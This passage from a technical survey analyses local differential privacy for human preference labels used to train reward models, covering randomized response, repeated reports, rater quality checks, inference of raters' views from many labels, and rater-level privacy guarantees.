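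A model can have a small error on the collected items and still have inaccurate weights. If the two responses in every item had the same length, for example, the model could not learn how much raters care about length from any number of labels. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore add a coverage condition, which requires the items to vary in every direction the weights can represent. When it holds, stochastic gradient descent that uses each label only once also achieves an error proportional to 1/((2p − 1)√n), apart from a very slowly growing term.

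### Local noise costs more than central noise

The same paper compares this with a central method, which trains on the true labels and adds one random term to the loss function. In the published abstract, Chowdhury and colleagues give the extra error as

$$\frac{1}{e^\varepsilon-1}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \ \text{ (local)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon n} \ \text{ (central)}.$$

As the dataset grows, the error added by central privacy shrinks much faster than the error added by local privacy. With d = 100, ε = 1 and constants ignored, the ordinary error at 10,000 labels is 0.1, local privacy adds 0.058 and central privacy adds 0.001. At a million labels, the ordinary error is 0.01, local privacy adds 0.0058 and central privacy adds 0.00001. Local privacy therefore adds 58% to the error at either size, while the share added by central privacy drops from 1% to 0.1%. The central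 figures may be optimistic, since the full text proves them only as a lower bound and the method it analyses could do worse by a factor of about d.

Chowdhury and colleagues checked how the three methods rank by error in simulations without human raters or language models. They drew the true weights and the features from a normal distribution, with 3, 5 or 10 dimensions, and generated between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons. They repeated each sample size 100 times at ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. They plot the results for five dimensions, where every method improved with more data. Training without privacy had the smallest error in these results, followed by the central method and then randomized response.

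The simulations may overstate how much error local privacy adds. All three methods used the same untuned learning rate, 0.1. At ε = 0.1, the average gradient of the debiased loss is 5% of its true length, so some of the extra error could come from slow training instead of noisy labels.

### What later theory changed

*Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) shows that the likelihood with flips built in has an error bound at every ε above zero. Standard theory limits the error in the flipped probability q, since the model fits q directly. Because q equals (2p − 1)σ(Δ) plus a constant, the error in the true preference is 1/(2p − 1) times the error in q. This argument does not require the loss to be convex. The threshold in Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, which made this likelihood seem unsuitable for strong privacy, therefore came from their method of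 proof. When Weng, He and Zhou trained language models at ε = 0.5, the two losses performed about equally well.

The choice between the losses is therefore practical. The likelihood loss is bounded below on each label and works better with a flexible network, while the debiased loss is easier to optimize in a linear model.

Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, also use the likelihood version to fit a reward model, and then train a language model with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Earlier bounds on the language model's shortfall in reward shrank in proportion to 1/((2p − 1)√n). Wu and colleagues include the penalty in the measure of success, and their bound on this different measure shrinks faster as n grows, in proportion to 1/((2p − 1)²n). Both bounds require the same increase in the number of labels,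 n, to offset a fall in 2p − 1. If 2p − 1 falls from 1 to a quarter, n has to rise 16-fold.

The paper also covers online training, where the model generates new responses as labels come in. The total shortfall then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, multiplied by 1/(2p − 1)². The online algorithm requires too much computation to run in practice, so the experiments test only the offline version.

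Most of these proofs are for linear rewards and have little bearing on neural networks. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) obtains the optimal dependence on local privacy for general function classes, but it trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model. It codes the labels as +1 and −1, divides them by 2p − 1, and fits them with a squared error. For two rounds at 0.75, the labels become +4 and −4.

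Zhou, Wu and Orabona, cited earlier for the debiased-label formula, also consider an attacker who can inspect the data and change a fraction α of the labels. If the attacker acts before randomization, as a dishonest rater would, the resulting error is proportional to α when the items have good coverage. If the attacker changes the randomized labels afterwards, for instance in a vendor's database, the error bound is larger by a factor of 1/(2p − 1).

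Correcting for two rounds of flipping magnifies the effect of tampering with the reports. Changing a true label from 1 to 0 moves it by 1, but changing a two-round report moves the corrected label from 2.5 to −1.5, a distance of 4. Altering 1% of the reports can therefore do as much damage as altering 4% of the true labels. Malicious software that changed the answer stored between the two rounds would have twice the effect of changing the true label. Using two rounds of randomized response makes it more important to protect the database from tampering, even though the database holds less sensitive information.

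Some companies ask raters to choose the best of several responses instead of two. Under ordinary randomized response, the data needed grows quickly with the number of options, K. In *Convex Optimization with Local Label Differential Privacy*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2026) reduce the growth of the error from K to √K when privacy is strong. In their method, each device sends a random subset of the options, which includes the true choice with probability 1/2 and every other option with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). They prove that no method can improve on √K, even if the company chooses each question after seeing the earlier replies. The improvement matters for long lists but offers little for a choice between two responses.

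### The price in labels

The error bounds contain unspecified constants, but for closely matched items the price of privacy is easy to calculate. Code A as +1 and B as −1. For an item that divides raters evenly, the true label has a variance of 1. The corrected report is +1/(2p − 1) or −1/(2p − 1), so its variance is 1/(2p − 1)². Averaging n labels divides the variance by n, so to reach the same precision the developer needs

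$$\frac{1}{(2p-1)^2}$$

times as many labels. Wu and colleagues express the same cost as an effective sample size of (2p − 1)²n.

One round at ε = ln 3 (p = 0.75) has 2p − 1 = 0.5, so training takes 4 times as many labels as it would with true ones. Two such rounds have 2P − 1 = 0.25, so training takes 16 times as many. A project that would have needed 10,000 true labels needs 40,000 with one round and 160,000 with two. Wu and colleagues ran their experiments on a public dataset with 38,821 training pairs. After two such rounds, those labels would be about as informative as 2,400 unflipped ones.

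The number of flipped labels needed to match one unflipped label rises steeply as ε falls, from 1.7 at ε = 2 to 4.7 at ε = 1, about 17 at ε = 0.5 and about 400 at ε = 0.1. Two rounds with p₁ at 0.75 and p₂ at 0.55 also require 400. At ε = 0.1, even the largest of Chowdhury and colleagues' simulated datasets, with 10,000 comparisons, was equivalent to only about 25 unflipped labels.

Items with a clear favourite cost more still. The information that one report carries about Δ is (dq/dΔ)²/(q(1 − q)), and comparing this with the information in a true label gives a multiplier of

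$$\frac{1}{(2p-1)^2}\cdot\frac{q(1-q)}{\sigma(\Delta)\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))}.$$

The second fraction is 1 for an even item and grows as the preference gets stronger. When Δ = 1, one round takes 4.8 times as many labels and two rounds take 20. When Δ = 3, the multipliers are about 18 and 84. True labels on such an item rarely disagree, which makes them precise, and random flips greatly reduce that precision. The multipliers of 4 and 16 are therefore minimums, and a dataset full of lopsided comparisons will need more labels.

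### Why repeated reports help only so far

A developer can recover some of this loss by requesting the same label several times and averaging the reports, but averaging reduces only the noise that the instantaneous round added.

Let a = 2p₁ − 1 and b = 2p₂ − 1, and keep the coding of +1 and −1. If the true label is y, the stored answer s has mean ay and variance 1 − a². Given s, each report has mean bs and variance 1 − b². The average of k reports therefore has mean aby, so dividing it by ab gives an estimate that is correct on average. Its noise variance is

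$$\frac{1-a^2}{a^2} + \frac{1-b^2}{k\,a^2b^2}.$$

The first term comes from the permanent round. All k reports share the same stored answer, so averaging them cannot reduce this term. The second term comes from the instantaneous round and shrinks in proportion to 1/k. With a = b = 0.5, the total is 3 + 12/k, which is 15 for one report and approaches 3 as k grows.

For an evenly divided item, adding the true label's variance of 1 gives the multiplier for the number of labels needed. The multiplier is 16 for one report and approaches 4, the multiplier for the permanent round alone, as the number of reports k grows. The last column of the table shows the multiplier for a different design, in which the device flips the label only once, with a keep probability chosen to give the same privacy loss as the k reports together.

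| Reports of each label | Noise variance | Privacy loss | Labels needed, two rounds | Labels needed, one stored flip with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.51 | 16 times | 16 times |
| 2 | 9 | 0.85 | 10 times | 6.3 times |
| 3 | 7 | 1.01 | 8 times | 4.6 times |
| 5 | 5.4 | 1.09 | 6.4 times | 4.1 times |
| 10 | 4.2 | 1.10 | 5.2 times | 4.0 times |
| Unlimited | 3 | 1.10 | 4 times | 4 times |

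A likelihood that uses the full count of reports for A and B would work slightly better than averaging the reports. It would lower the multiplier for three reports from 8 to 7.7, but the limit would still be 4.

Repeated reports can save raters' time because the device sends them without asking the rater again. To match 1,000 true labels, a company needs 16,000 judgements if it requests each label once, and 10,000 if it requests each label twice. Requesting more than about five reports per label adds little.

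The company also has to keep track of which reports come from the same label. Suppose it collects ten reports of each of 1,000 labels and treats them as 10,000 separate labels. The debiased gradient is still right on average, but the company will think it has the equivalent of 625 true labels when it has only about 192, so its error bars will be too narrow by a factor of 1.8.

### When the second round is worth its cost

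If each label leaves the device once and the company saves the report, the second round has no advantage. A single round with a keep probability of 0.625 has the same privacy loss and the same 16-fold increase in the number of labels needed as two rounds at 0.75. If the device stores that single result, the loss stays at 0.51 however often the company asks, whereas under two rounds it could rise to 1.10. A developer willing to accept 1.10 can use a single round at 0.75 and collect a quarter as many labels. One-time RAPPOR, with its keep probability set directly from the desired ε, is therefore the sensible choice for one-time collection.

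Sending several reports doesn't change this if one party receives them all. As the table shows, a single stored flip with the same total loss never needs more labels. Weng and colleagues cite a general result that explains this pattern. Any ε-private randomizer for a binary label is equivalent to randomized response at that ε followed by processing that doesn't use the true label. That processing can only discard information, and in the two-round scheme the instantaneous flips discard a great deal of it.

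The second round is useful when different parties see different numbers of reports. Suppose ten organisations each request a label directly from the rater's device. With two rounds at 0.75, the rater's privacy loss to each organisation is 0.51, and it reaches 1.10 only if they pool their reports. With one stored flip at 0.75, the loss to each organisation is already 1.10. If a single company collects the labels and passes them on, however, it can train on the more accurate one-round reports and add the second flip before sharing them. It would learn no more about the rater than it eventually would from repeated two-round reports, and it would need only 4 times as many labels instead of 16.

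Two rounds also help when nobody knows how much precision the project will need. The company can begin with one report of each label, at a privacy loss of 0.51, and request more only if the reward model is too inaccurate, whereas a single flip fixes both the privacy loss and the noise at the start. But if the company stops after two or three reports, a single flip with the same privacy loss would have needed roughly 40% fewer labels.

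## What happens when a rater judges the same pair again

A device can send any number of reports from one click. If the company shows the rater the same item again, the rater clicks a second time and may choose differently, so the device needs a rule for which stored answer to use. RAPPOR keeps one noisy answer for each distinct true value and reuses it whenever that value returns, which works well for values such as a browser's homepage. For a preference label, the "value" could be the answer "first" on any item, the item itself, or a particular answer to a particular item. The privacy guarantee depends on which of these the device uses.

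### How often raters change their answers

Raters contradict themselves fairly often. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and people could answer "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may be ties. If all 24 were reversals, the result would fit raters who pick their favoured response 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

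Other evidence comes from related tasks. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), three evaluators saw three repeated items each and agreed with themselves on eight of the nine (89%). In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies on a scale of about 100 points. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases where someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of them and had made one up on the spot in 14. These cases don't show how common contradictions are. For near-identical exchanges, the paper reports a contradiction rate of 20% in its main results and 55% in a robustness check that counts far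 more pairs.

The same paper reports that in a second dataset, PluriHarms, filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful in 18.6% of cases. This figure doesn't involve repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much a rater's scores vary across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, compared with random selections of that rater's scores. By this measure, a careful rater who finds some of those prompts dangerous and others harmless could also look inconsistent.

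A changed answer can also be an improvement. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater scored some images again six months later. Agreement between the two sets of scores was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers think the scores changed mainly because the rater had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people.

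### One noisy answer for every "first"

The most literal version of RAPPOR treats the click as the value. The device draws one noisy answer for "first" and another for "second", then reuses them for every item the rater judges. At p₁ = 0.75, it keeps both answers with probability 0.75² = 56.25%, so every stored answer matches the rater's click. It flips both with probability 0.25² = 6.25%, so every stored answer is the opposite of the click. With the remaining probability of 37.5%, it flips only one, so the stored answer is the same for every item, whatever the rater clicks.

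If a rater's stored answers are all the same, they are useless to the company. If they vary between items, the odds are 56.25 to 6.25, or 9 to 1, that they are all true rather than all false. A single item with a known answer shows which. For example, if the rater must have preferred a clear summary to gibberish, and the stored answer matches, then the stored answer on refugees is also true. Only the instantaneous noise still protects that answer, and the company can average out the noise over repeated reports.

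The instantaneous noise also delays the discovery, but only briefly. Suppose p₂ is 0.75 and the company includes 20 items with obvious answers, half of which are "first". The reports will match the obvious answer about 15 times if the record is faithful, 10 times if it is constant and 5 times if it is inverted. Companies use such questions to find careless raters, so routine quality control would expose many raters' entire records.

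This design is also bad for training. The correction for random flips still works on average across many raters, but one rater's labels are all wrong together, so collecting more labels from the same raters cannot remove that error.

### One noisy answer per item

The two-round procedure described earlier for the refugee item stores the noisy answer for each item. When the rater sees the item again, the device ignores the new click and reports from the stored answer. Every report depends only on the first click, so the limit of ln 3 covers all the rater's answers on that item, however often they change their mind.

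Few methods can offer this for changing data. Arcolezi and Palamidessi (2022), in *Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy*, prove that the total privacy loss grows without limit if each report reveals at least a fixed amount α about the current answer. The total exceeds any chosen ε after about ε/α reports, so at α = 0.1 a limit of ln 3 is reached after about 11 reports. Storage per item avoids this problem because later reports reveal nothing new about later answers.

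For the same reason, the company never learns that a rater changed their mind. If a rater favours tighter limits on refugees in January and looser ones in June, the company's reports will still reflect the January answer. This does little harm to the reward model, because the company can show the item to another rater and get a new opinion with independent noise.

Mistakes are a bigger problem, but the device can let the rater undo a click until the session ends and randomize the answer only then. The company can treat the item as new if it later improves its guidelines, but each restart raises the limit on privacy loss for that item by ln 3.

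Storing one answer per item gives uncertain raters some extra protection. If a rater would choose tighter limits 80% of the time, the stored answer matches that leaning with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65%. A rater with a firm opinion doesn't get this extra protection, so the privacy guarantee can't depend on it.

Letting raters review and correct their stored answers would probably not work. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between chatbot responses and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. At p₁ = 0.75, a device that displayed its stored answers would show the wrong one for a quarter of items, and most raters would not notice. The wrong answers might also influence raters' later choices, as such swaps did in earlier experiments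 that Wu cites. The device should therefore never show the stored answer.

### One noisy answer per item and answer

A device can reflect changes in a rater's choice by storing two noisy answers for each item, one for when the rater picks response A and one for response B. When the rater switches from A to B, the stored answer the device uses also changes from A to B 56.25% of the time. It changes from B to A 6.25% of the time and stays the same the remaining 37.5%.

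Erlingsson and colleagues discuss a person whose true value strictly alternates between a and b. An attacker with enough reports can separate the odd-numbered reports from the even-numbered ones and learn both noisy answers with near certainty. The attacker still cannot be certain of a and b, but may learn more than usual if the two are correlated.

With a preference label the correlation is complete, because if a is one response, b must be the other. Suppose an attacker knows that a rater alternates between A and B, and sees noisy answers of A on odd days and B on even days. The odds are then 9 to 1 that the true answers follow the same pattern. This doubles the limit to 2 ln 3, or about 2.20, and the attacker's confidence in the pattern can rise from 50% to 90%. If both noisy answers are the same, the evidence from one cancels the evidence from the other, and the attacker learns nothing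 about the order. For a rater who always gives the same true answer, the reports can never distinguish A from B by more than the original limit of ln 3.

The doubled limit protects the answers but not the timing of changes. Arcolezi and Palamidessi call this kind of guarantee privacy "on the users' values". Under their definition, the device receives every possible value once, in shuffled order, and the guarantee limits what the outputs can reveal about that order. With k possible values, RAPPOR's limit is kε∞, or 2ε∞ for a preference label. The shuffled order contains no information about when the real values changed.

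In their example, a user has the values 1, 1, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 1, 3. The device happens to have stored 2 as the noisy answer for both 1 and 2, and 3 as the noisy answer for 3. The server therefore receives 2 every time except in the fourth and ninth places, where it receives 3. These reports don't reveal any true value with certainty, but they do show that the value changed in those two places, though not that it changed in the sixth.

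The same can happen to a rater. If the stored answer is A in January and B in June, the rater must have changed their mind, because otherwise the device would have reused the January answer. The instantaneous noise obscures this when the company has few reports. A January report and a June report differ 53% of the time after a change of mind and 37.5% of the time without one, so a single mismatch is weak evidence. But if the company has 20 reports from each month, and the number favouring A falls from about 15 to about 5, the change is obvious. On a political item, a change of mind just after an election could itself be sensitive.

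A device can hide the timing better by drawing a new permanent answer each time the rater sees the item. For two showings, the limit is again 2 ln 3, but it now covers the timing as well as the answers. However, the higher limit also applies to raters who never change their minds, and each further showing adds another ln 3. This option is reasonable only if the company won't show an item more than two or three times.

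### Finding careless raters through the noise

Companies often repeat items to find raters who aren't paying attention. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who considers a share η of items carefully and guesses on the rest. Even a careful rater sometimes gives a different answer the second time, with probability δ/2. The two answers to a repeated item then agree with probability

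$$\frac12 + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}.$$

This is 50% for someone who always guesses and 95% for a fully careful rater with δ = 0.1. The alternative is to have an expert check some of each rater's labels, but raters can reasonably disagree with an expert. Liu and colleagues estimate that an expert would need to check 100 to 500 labels per rater on three of the four datasets they examined.

With per-item storage, checking for self-agreement is useless for telling careful raters from careless ones. Both reports come from the same stored answer, so they agree with probability p₂² + (1 − p₂)², regardless of how that answer was chosen. At p₂ = 0.75, the rate is 62.5% for a careful rater, a guesser or a script that clicks at random.

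The table shows how often two reports of a repeated item agree when each round keeps the answer with probability 0.75. The last column shows how many repeated items are needed to tell a perfectly consistent rater from a guesser, with a 5% chance of misclassifying either one.

| How the device handles a repeated item | Consistent rater | Guesser | Repeated items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the true answers | 100% | 50% | 5 |
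| One noisy answer per item | 62.5% | 62.5% | No number is enough |
| One noisy answer per item and answer | 62.5% | 54.7% | About 430 |
| New permanent answer at each showing | 53.1% | 50% | About 2,800 |

For routine projects, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. With one noisy answer for each combination of item and answer, and 5% of items repeated, a rater would have to judge about 8,600 items before the check became reliable. The company could still estimate the average consistency of all its raters, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points if they repeated 10,000 items in total.

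Questions with known answers are more useful because the company compares each report with a fixed answer instead of another noisy report. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend questions that have a clear answer but look like ordinary items. They choose the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident, and suggest using between a few tens and a hundred. In their experiment with 90 people, these questions distinguished accurate raters from inaccurate ones better than obvious checks such as "Please select the first option".

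If a rater answers a share c of these questions correctly, and the combined keep probability is P, the reports match the known answers at a rate of

$$\frac12 + (2P-1)\left(c-\frac12\right).$$

Suppose a careful rater gets 95% of questions right and a guesser gets 50%. Telling them apart, again with a 5% chance of error for each, takes the following number of questions:

| Noise | Careful rater's matches | Guesser's matches | Questions needed |
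|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 50% | 11 |
| One round at 0.75 | 72.5% | 50% | About 50 |
| Two rounds at 0.75 | 61.3% | 50% | About 210 |

After two rounds, even the upper end of the recommended range is too small to detect a careless rater. A rater who guesses on half of the items is even harder to detect, and telling them apart from a careful rater takes about 830 questions.

A company would also have to change how it acts on failed checks. *Play Favorites* (2025) removed any annotator who repeatedly failed attention checks and had others redo the work. After two rounds at 0.75, a rater who answers every check correctly still appears to fail 37.5% of them, and appears to pass five in a row only 9.5% of the time. A company that kept a strict rule about failures would dismiss many of its best raters.

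If the company requested many reports of each known answer, it would need only about 50 questions instead of 210, because averaging removes the instantaneous noise. This reveals little about the rater, since anyone could guess the answers. But if the company requests extra reports only for these questions, a rater who monitors the software can identify them and answer only those carefully. Sending these answers without noise has the same weakness.

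The device could instead grade the rater's true answers and send only a pass or fail result, with a little noise added. Eleven questions would then be nearly enough. But the device would need the correct answers, and a dishonest rater might extract them.

### Recognizing an item that has changed slightly

Researchers often repeat a pair with the responses in reverse order, because position affects choices. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none mentioned its position. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight annotators each saw three pairs again with the responses reversed, at least 12 items after the original. They were rating how similar the responses were, but the same check works for preferences.

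Showing the same pair in reverse order can cause two problems. If the device stores the word "first", that word refers to the other response after the swap, so the reports contradict each other. If the device treats the reversed pair as a new item, it draws a second permanent answer for the same preference, and the limit on privacy loss rises to 2 ln 3. The device avoids both problems if it stores which response won and recognizes the pair in either order.

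The company then can't use repeats to measure one rater's position bias, but it can measure the average bias by randomizing the order when raters first see each item. If raters choose the first response 55% of the time, about 51.3% of two-round reports will favour it. Detecting this bias therefore takes about 16 times as many labels as it would without noise.

If someone corrects a typo in a prompt, software that looks for an exact match will treat the item as new. Suppose the company shows a rater five slightly different versions of the refugee item, and the rater's preference is the same each time. A majority vote identifies that preference 72% of the time with one two-round report of each version, and 90% of the time with unlimited reports of each. A company could create such copies accidentally while cleaning up its prompts, or deliberately to get around the limit.

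The device could compare the meaning of items by converting their text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measuring how similar these are. Ghafouri and colleagues searched for similar prompts in this way. In PluriHarms, seven pairs passed a similarity threshold of 0.7, but only three of them made the same request in different words. In the other four, one prompt was meaningfully more harmful than the other. A device that reused its stored answers at this threshold would often report an answer to the wrong question, while a much higher threshold would miss reworded copies. Even perfect matching would not solve the problem of different items that all draw on one opinion.

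### Several accounts, and who keeps the stored answers

A rater may work for several labelling vendors or have more than one account with the same vendor. If someone can link these accounts and each draws its own permanent answer, the guarantee weakens just as it does with separate devices. When the stored answers all agree, the odds that they match the rater's true preference are 27 to 1 (96.4%) with three accounts and 243 to 1 (99.6%) with five. These are worst cases, because three independent permanent answers agree only about 44% of the time.

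Vendors could coordinate through a shared register of raters, but it would be another sensitive database. Erlingsson and colleagues list as an advantage of RAPPOR that it has no database of respondents, which might be breached. It would be safer for each rater to hold a secret key. Each vendor's software would combine the key with the item's text to calculate whether to flip the answer. The same rater and item would then always produce the same decision, without a shared register or stored answers. But anyone who obtained the key could calculate which answers had been flipped and reverse them, so the software must never send the key to the vendor.

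The stored answers can also expose a rater if someone gets access to the device. If the device stores one noisy answer per item, it can delete the true click after randomizing it. Someone who copies the stored answers then learns no more than the company could from unlimited reports.

The file can be much more revealing when the device keeps a separate noisy answer for each true answer to an item. RAPPOR draws a noisy answer only when a value first occurs. If the file contains an entry for "tighter limits" on the refugee item, the rater must have given that answer at least once, whatever noisy answer the entry holds. The device can prevent this by drawing both noisy answers before the rater clicks, which Arcolezi and Palamidessi mention as an equivalent way to run their own method. Drawing both in advance still doesn't protect against someone who has the file and many of the company's reports.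 For 62.5% of items, the two noisy answers differ, so that person can tell from the reports which one the device was using and therefore what the rater really chose.

With per-item storage, the company could keep the noisy answers itself. The privacy loss would be at most ln 3 per item, the limit the rater has already accepted, and the answers would survive if the rater changed laptops. The new laptop would have to fetch the stored answer instead of randomizing the next click on the same item, and the rater would have to trust the company to supply it.

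## What many different judgements reveal about one rater

Storing one noisy answer per item doesn't hide a belief that shapes a rater's answers to many items, because the noise is drawn independently for each item. Over 50 items, the noise partly averages out and the belief becomes detectable.

### Finding one belief in 50 labels

Suppose half of all raters favour strict immigration rules and half favour liberal ones. The company shows each rater 50 different items on immigration, each pairing a response that leans strict with one that leans liberal. Raters pick the response that matches their own view 80% of the time and the opposing response the other 20%, perhaps because it is better written. An attacker who knows which way each response leans wants to learn a rater's view.

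With true labels, the attacker takes the majority and is practically always right. Now suppose the device flips each label once with a keep probability of 0.75, for a privacy loss of ln 3 per label. A report matches the rater's view with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.65.$$

The attacker again picks the side with more reports, tossing a coin to break ties, and gets the view right for about 98% of raters. After two rounds at 0.75, each report matches the rater's view with probability 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.575, and the attacker is right for about 86% of raters.

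| Different items labelled | Attacker is right, one round at 0.75 | Attacker is right, two rounds at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 57.5% |
| 5 | 76% | 64% |
| 10 | 83% | 68% |
| 50 | 98% | 86% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 98% |

The last column applies when the company has only one report of each label. If the device answers repeated requests, the attacker can average out the instantaneous noise and recover all 50 stored answers, which raises the success rate from 86% to 98%.

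When a rater's belief predicts their choices less well, the attack still works but needs more labels. If the belief predicts only 60% of choices, then after one round of randomized response the attacker is 76% accurate with 50 labels and 99.9% accurate with 1,000. Someone who judges 100 items a day reaches 1,000 in two working weeks.

The calculation treats a rater's departures from their usual view as independent, which favours the attacker. A conservative rater who always prefers short answers, for example, might repeatedly choose the liberal response because it is shorter. But the calculation also counts all items equally, whereas a better attacker would give more weight to those that divide the two groups most sharply.

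The guarantee for a single label still holds. Each one-round report changes the odds on the rater's view by a factor of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, which is below the guarantee's limit of 3 for the label itself. But a typical rater sends about 15 more reports that match their view than don't, which gives odds of 1.86^15, or about 11,000 to 1. With two rounds, the typical odds are about 10 to 1.

Erlingsson and colleagues warn that RAPPOR can leak extra information when it collects highly correlated answers from one person. They expect careful collection design to handle most such cases, for example by limiting how many related categories each person reports. That is realistic for browser settings, since an engineer can see that two settings overlap. But the links between preference labels come from the raters' own beliefs, which nobody can list in advance.

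### Evidence from real people

Researchers have warned about this kind of inference more often than they have measured it. Jiang and colleagues write that preferences on politically charged prompts may expose a person's group membership as well as their opinions. In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) give the example of investment advisers who reveal their strategies and appetite for risk by rating a model's recommendations. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), which trains models to reproduce how individual annotators explain their labels, cautions that repeated behaviour may reflect demographic, cultural or ideological patterns. However, written explanations contain far more detail than a binary choice.

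The attack by Qi and colleagues described earlier comes closest to measuring what many judgements reveal about one rater. It traced survey records to their regions, but it concerns groups of people rather than one person's list of answers.

The evidence about text is stronger. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested two language models on posts from Debate.org and Reddit. Both reliably identified the writers' politics, even from discussions that were not openly political. The paper also cites earlier findings that everyday choices, such as drinking brewed tea or a latte, often correlate with private characteristics, including political leaning. Those choices are more like preference labels than posts are, but a correlation across a population can be much weaker than the 80% in the example.

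Work on personalization attempts a similar inference on purpose. *CoPL* (2025) tries to learn each user's preferences from about 8 or 16 labels. Its users are simulated and fall into groups that prioritize different qualities, such as helpfulness or honesty. Such a system is useful only if a few labels are enough to infer what kind of person gave them.

None of these works infers a real rater's politics from binary preference labels, so the 80% remains an assumption. A company could measure the figure by asking volunteers for both their labels and their political views.

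### A rater who keeps working

Better noise can't solve the problem for someone who keeps labelling indefinitely. The theorem in *Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy*, discussed earlier for changed answers, also applies to a stream of new items. If, for some fixed α above zero, no single report satisfies α-local differential privacy, then a sequence of ε/α or more reports cannot satisfy ε-local differential privacy, even if the device remembers everything it has seen and sent.

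The proof builds a worst case step by step. At the first step, some report changes the odds between two possible true answers by a factor of more than $e^{\alpha}$, because otherwise the step would satisfy α-privacy. Given that history, some report at the second step does the same for the second answer, so the odds between the two pairs of answers change by a factor of more than $e^{2\alpha}$. After τ steps, the odds between two complete sequences of true answers have changed by a factor of more than $e^{\tau\alpha}$, which is at least $e^{\varepsilon}$ when $\tau \geq \varepsilon/\alpha$.

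With two rounds at 0.75, the first report on each new item has a privacy loss of 0.51, so a rater's total exceeds a limit of 3 on the sixth label. With one round at 0.75, it exceeds that limit on the third. After 20 days at 100 new items a day, the totals are about 1,020 for two rounds and 2,200 for one, both too large to limit what the reports could reveal about the rater.

The total stays finite only if collection stops or each new label is less informative than the one before. Erlingsson and colleagues' idea of dividing the limit into small portions is an example of the second approach. Suppose a rater has a total limit of 3 and the device uses half of what remains on each new label. The tenth label then gets 0.003, and the company would need about 470,000 labels that noisy to match one unflipped label.

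The theorem concerns pairs of histories that differ at every step. If a rater's answers were unrelated, an attacker would learn a little about each one but could not combine them to infer anything more, even though the total privacy loss is enormous. That total becomes a practical threat when the answers share a cause, such as a political view.

### Protecting all of a rater's labels at once

To limit inferences about such a cause, the guarantee has to cover everything the rater submits. Zhang and colleagues define rater-level label privacy, which they call user-level label differential privacy, for n raters who give m labels each. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in the labels of one rater, and any set O of possible results,

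$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

The prompts and responses are public and are the same in both datasets, but any or all of the rater's m labels may change. With m = 1 this becomes the item-level guarantee. The term δ, which is zero for now, allows a small probability that the limit fails.

This definition limits the attack in the immigration example. The rater's view affects the reports only through the labels, so no attacker can shift the odds on that view by more than a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, however many items there are and however closely the labels follow the view. At a rater-level ε of ln 3, an attacker who starts at 50:50 can reach at most 75% confidence.

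*Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a local version, in which the device takes a rater's complete set of preferences as its input. Raters rank several responses instead of choosing between two. The main guarantee covers moving one response to a different place in one ranking, so the privacy losses from ten rankings at ε = 1 add up to 10 if only one response moves in each. If the rankings can change completely, the paper's general bound is 70 for lists of eight responses.

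The true worst case is somewhat lower for the mechanism Chen and colleagues propose, which reports a noisy version of the set of four responses the rater put in the top half. Reversing a ranking shifts the odds by a factor of at most $e^{4\varepsilon}$, so ten rankings at ε = 1 give a total privacy loss of at most 40. They leave a tight analysis to future work, but even 40 is far too high to protect anyone.

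### Why extra labels make the reward model worse

Zhang and colleagues work out what rater-level privacy costs when each label gets its own random flip. Compare a rater with the exact opposite rater, who would have given the other answer on all m items. Each report can change the odds between these two by a factor of p/(1 − p), where p is the keep probability, so m reports can change them by $(p/(1-p))^m$. To keep this at or below $e^{\varepsilon}$, the privacy loss of each label can be at most ε/m:

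$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon/m}}{1+e^{\varepsilon/m}}.$$

With 50 labels per rater and a rater-level ε of 3, each label gets an ε of 0.06. The device then keeps a true label 51.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

The correction for random flips described earlier still works at this noise level. Assuming that the items cover every direction the d weights can represent, Zhang and colleagues show that the error in the weights is at most of the order

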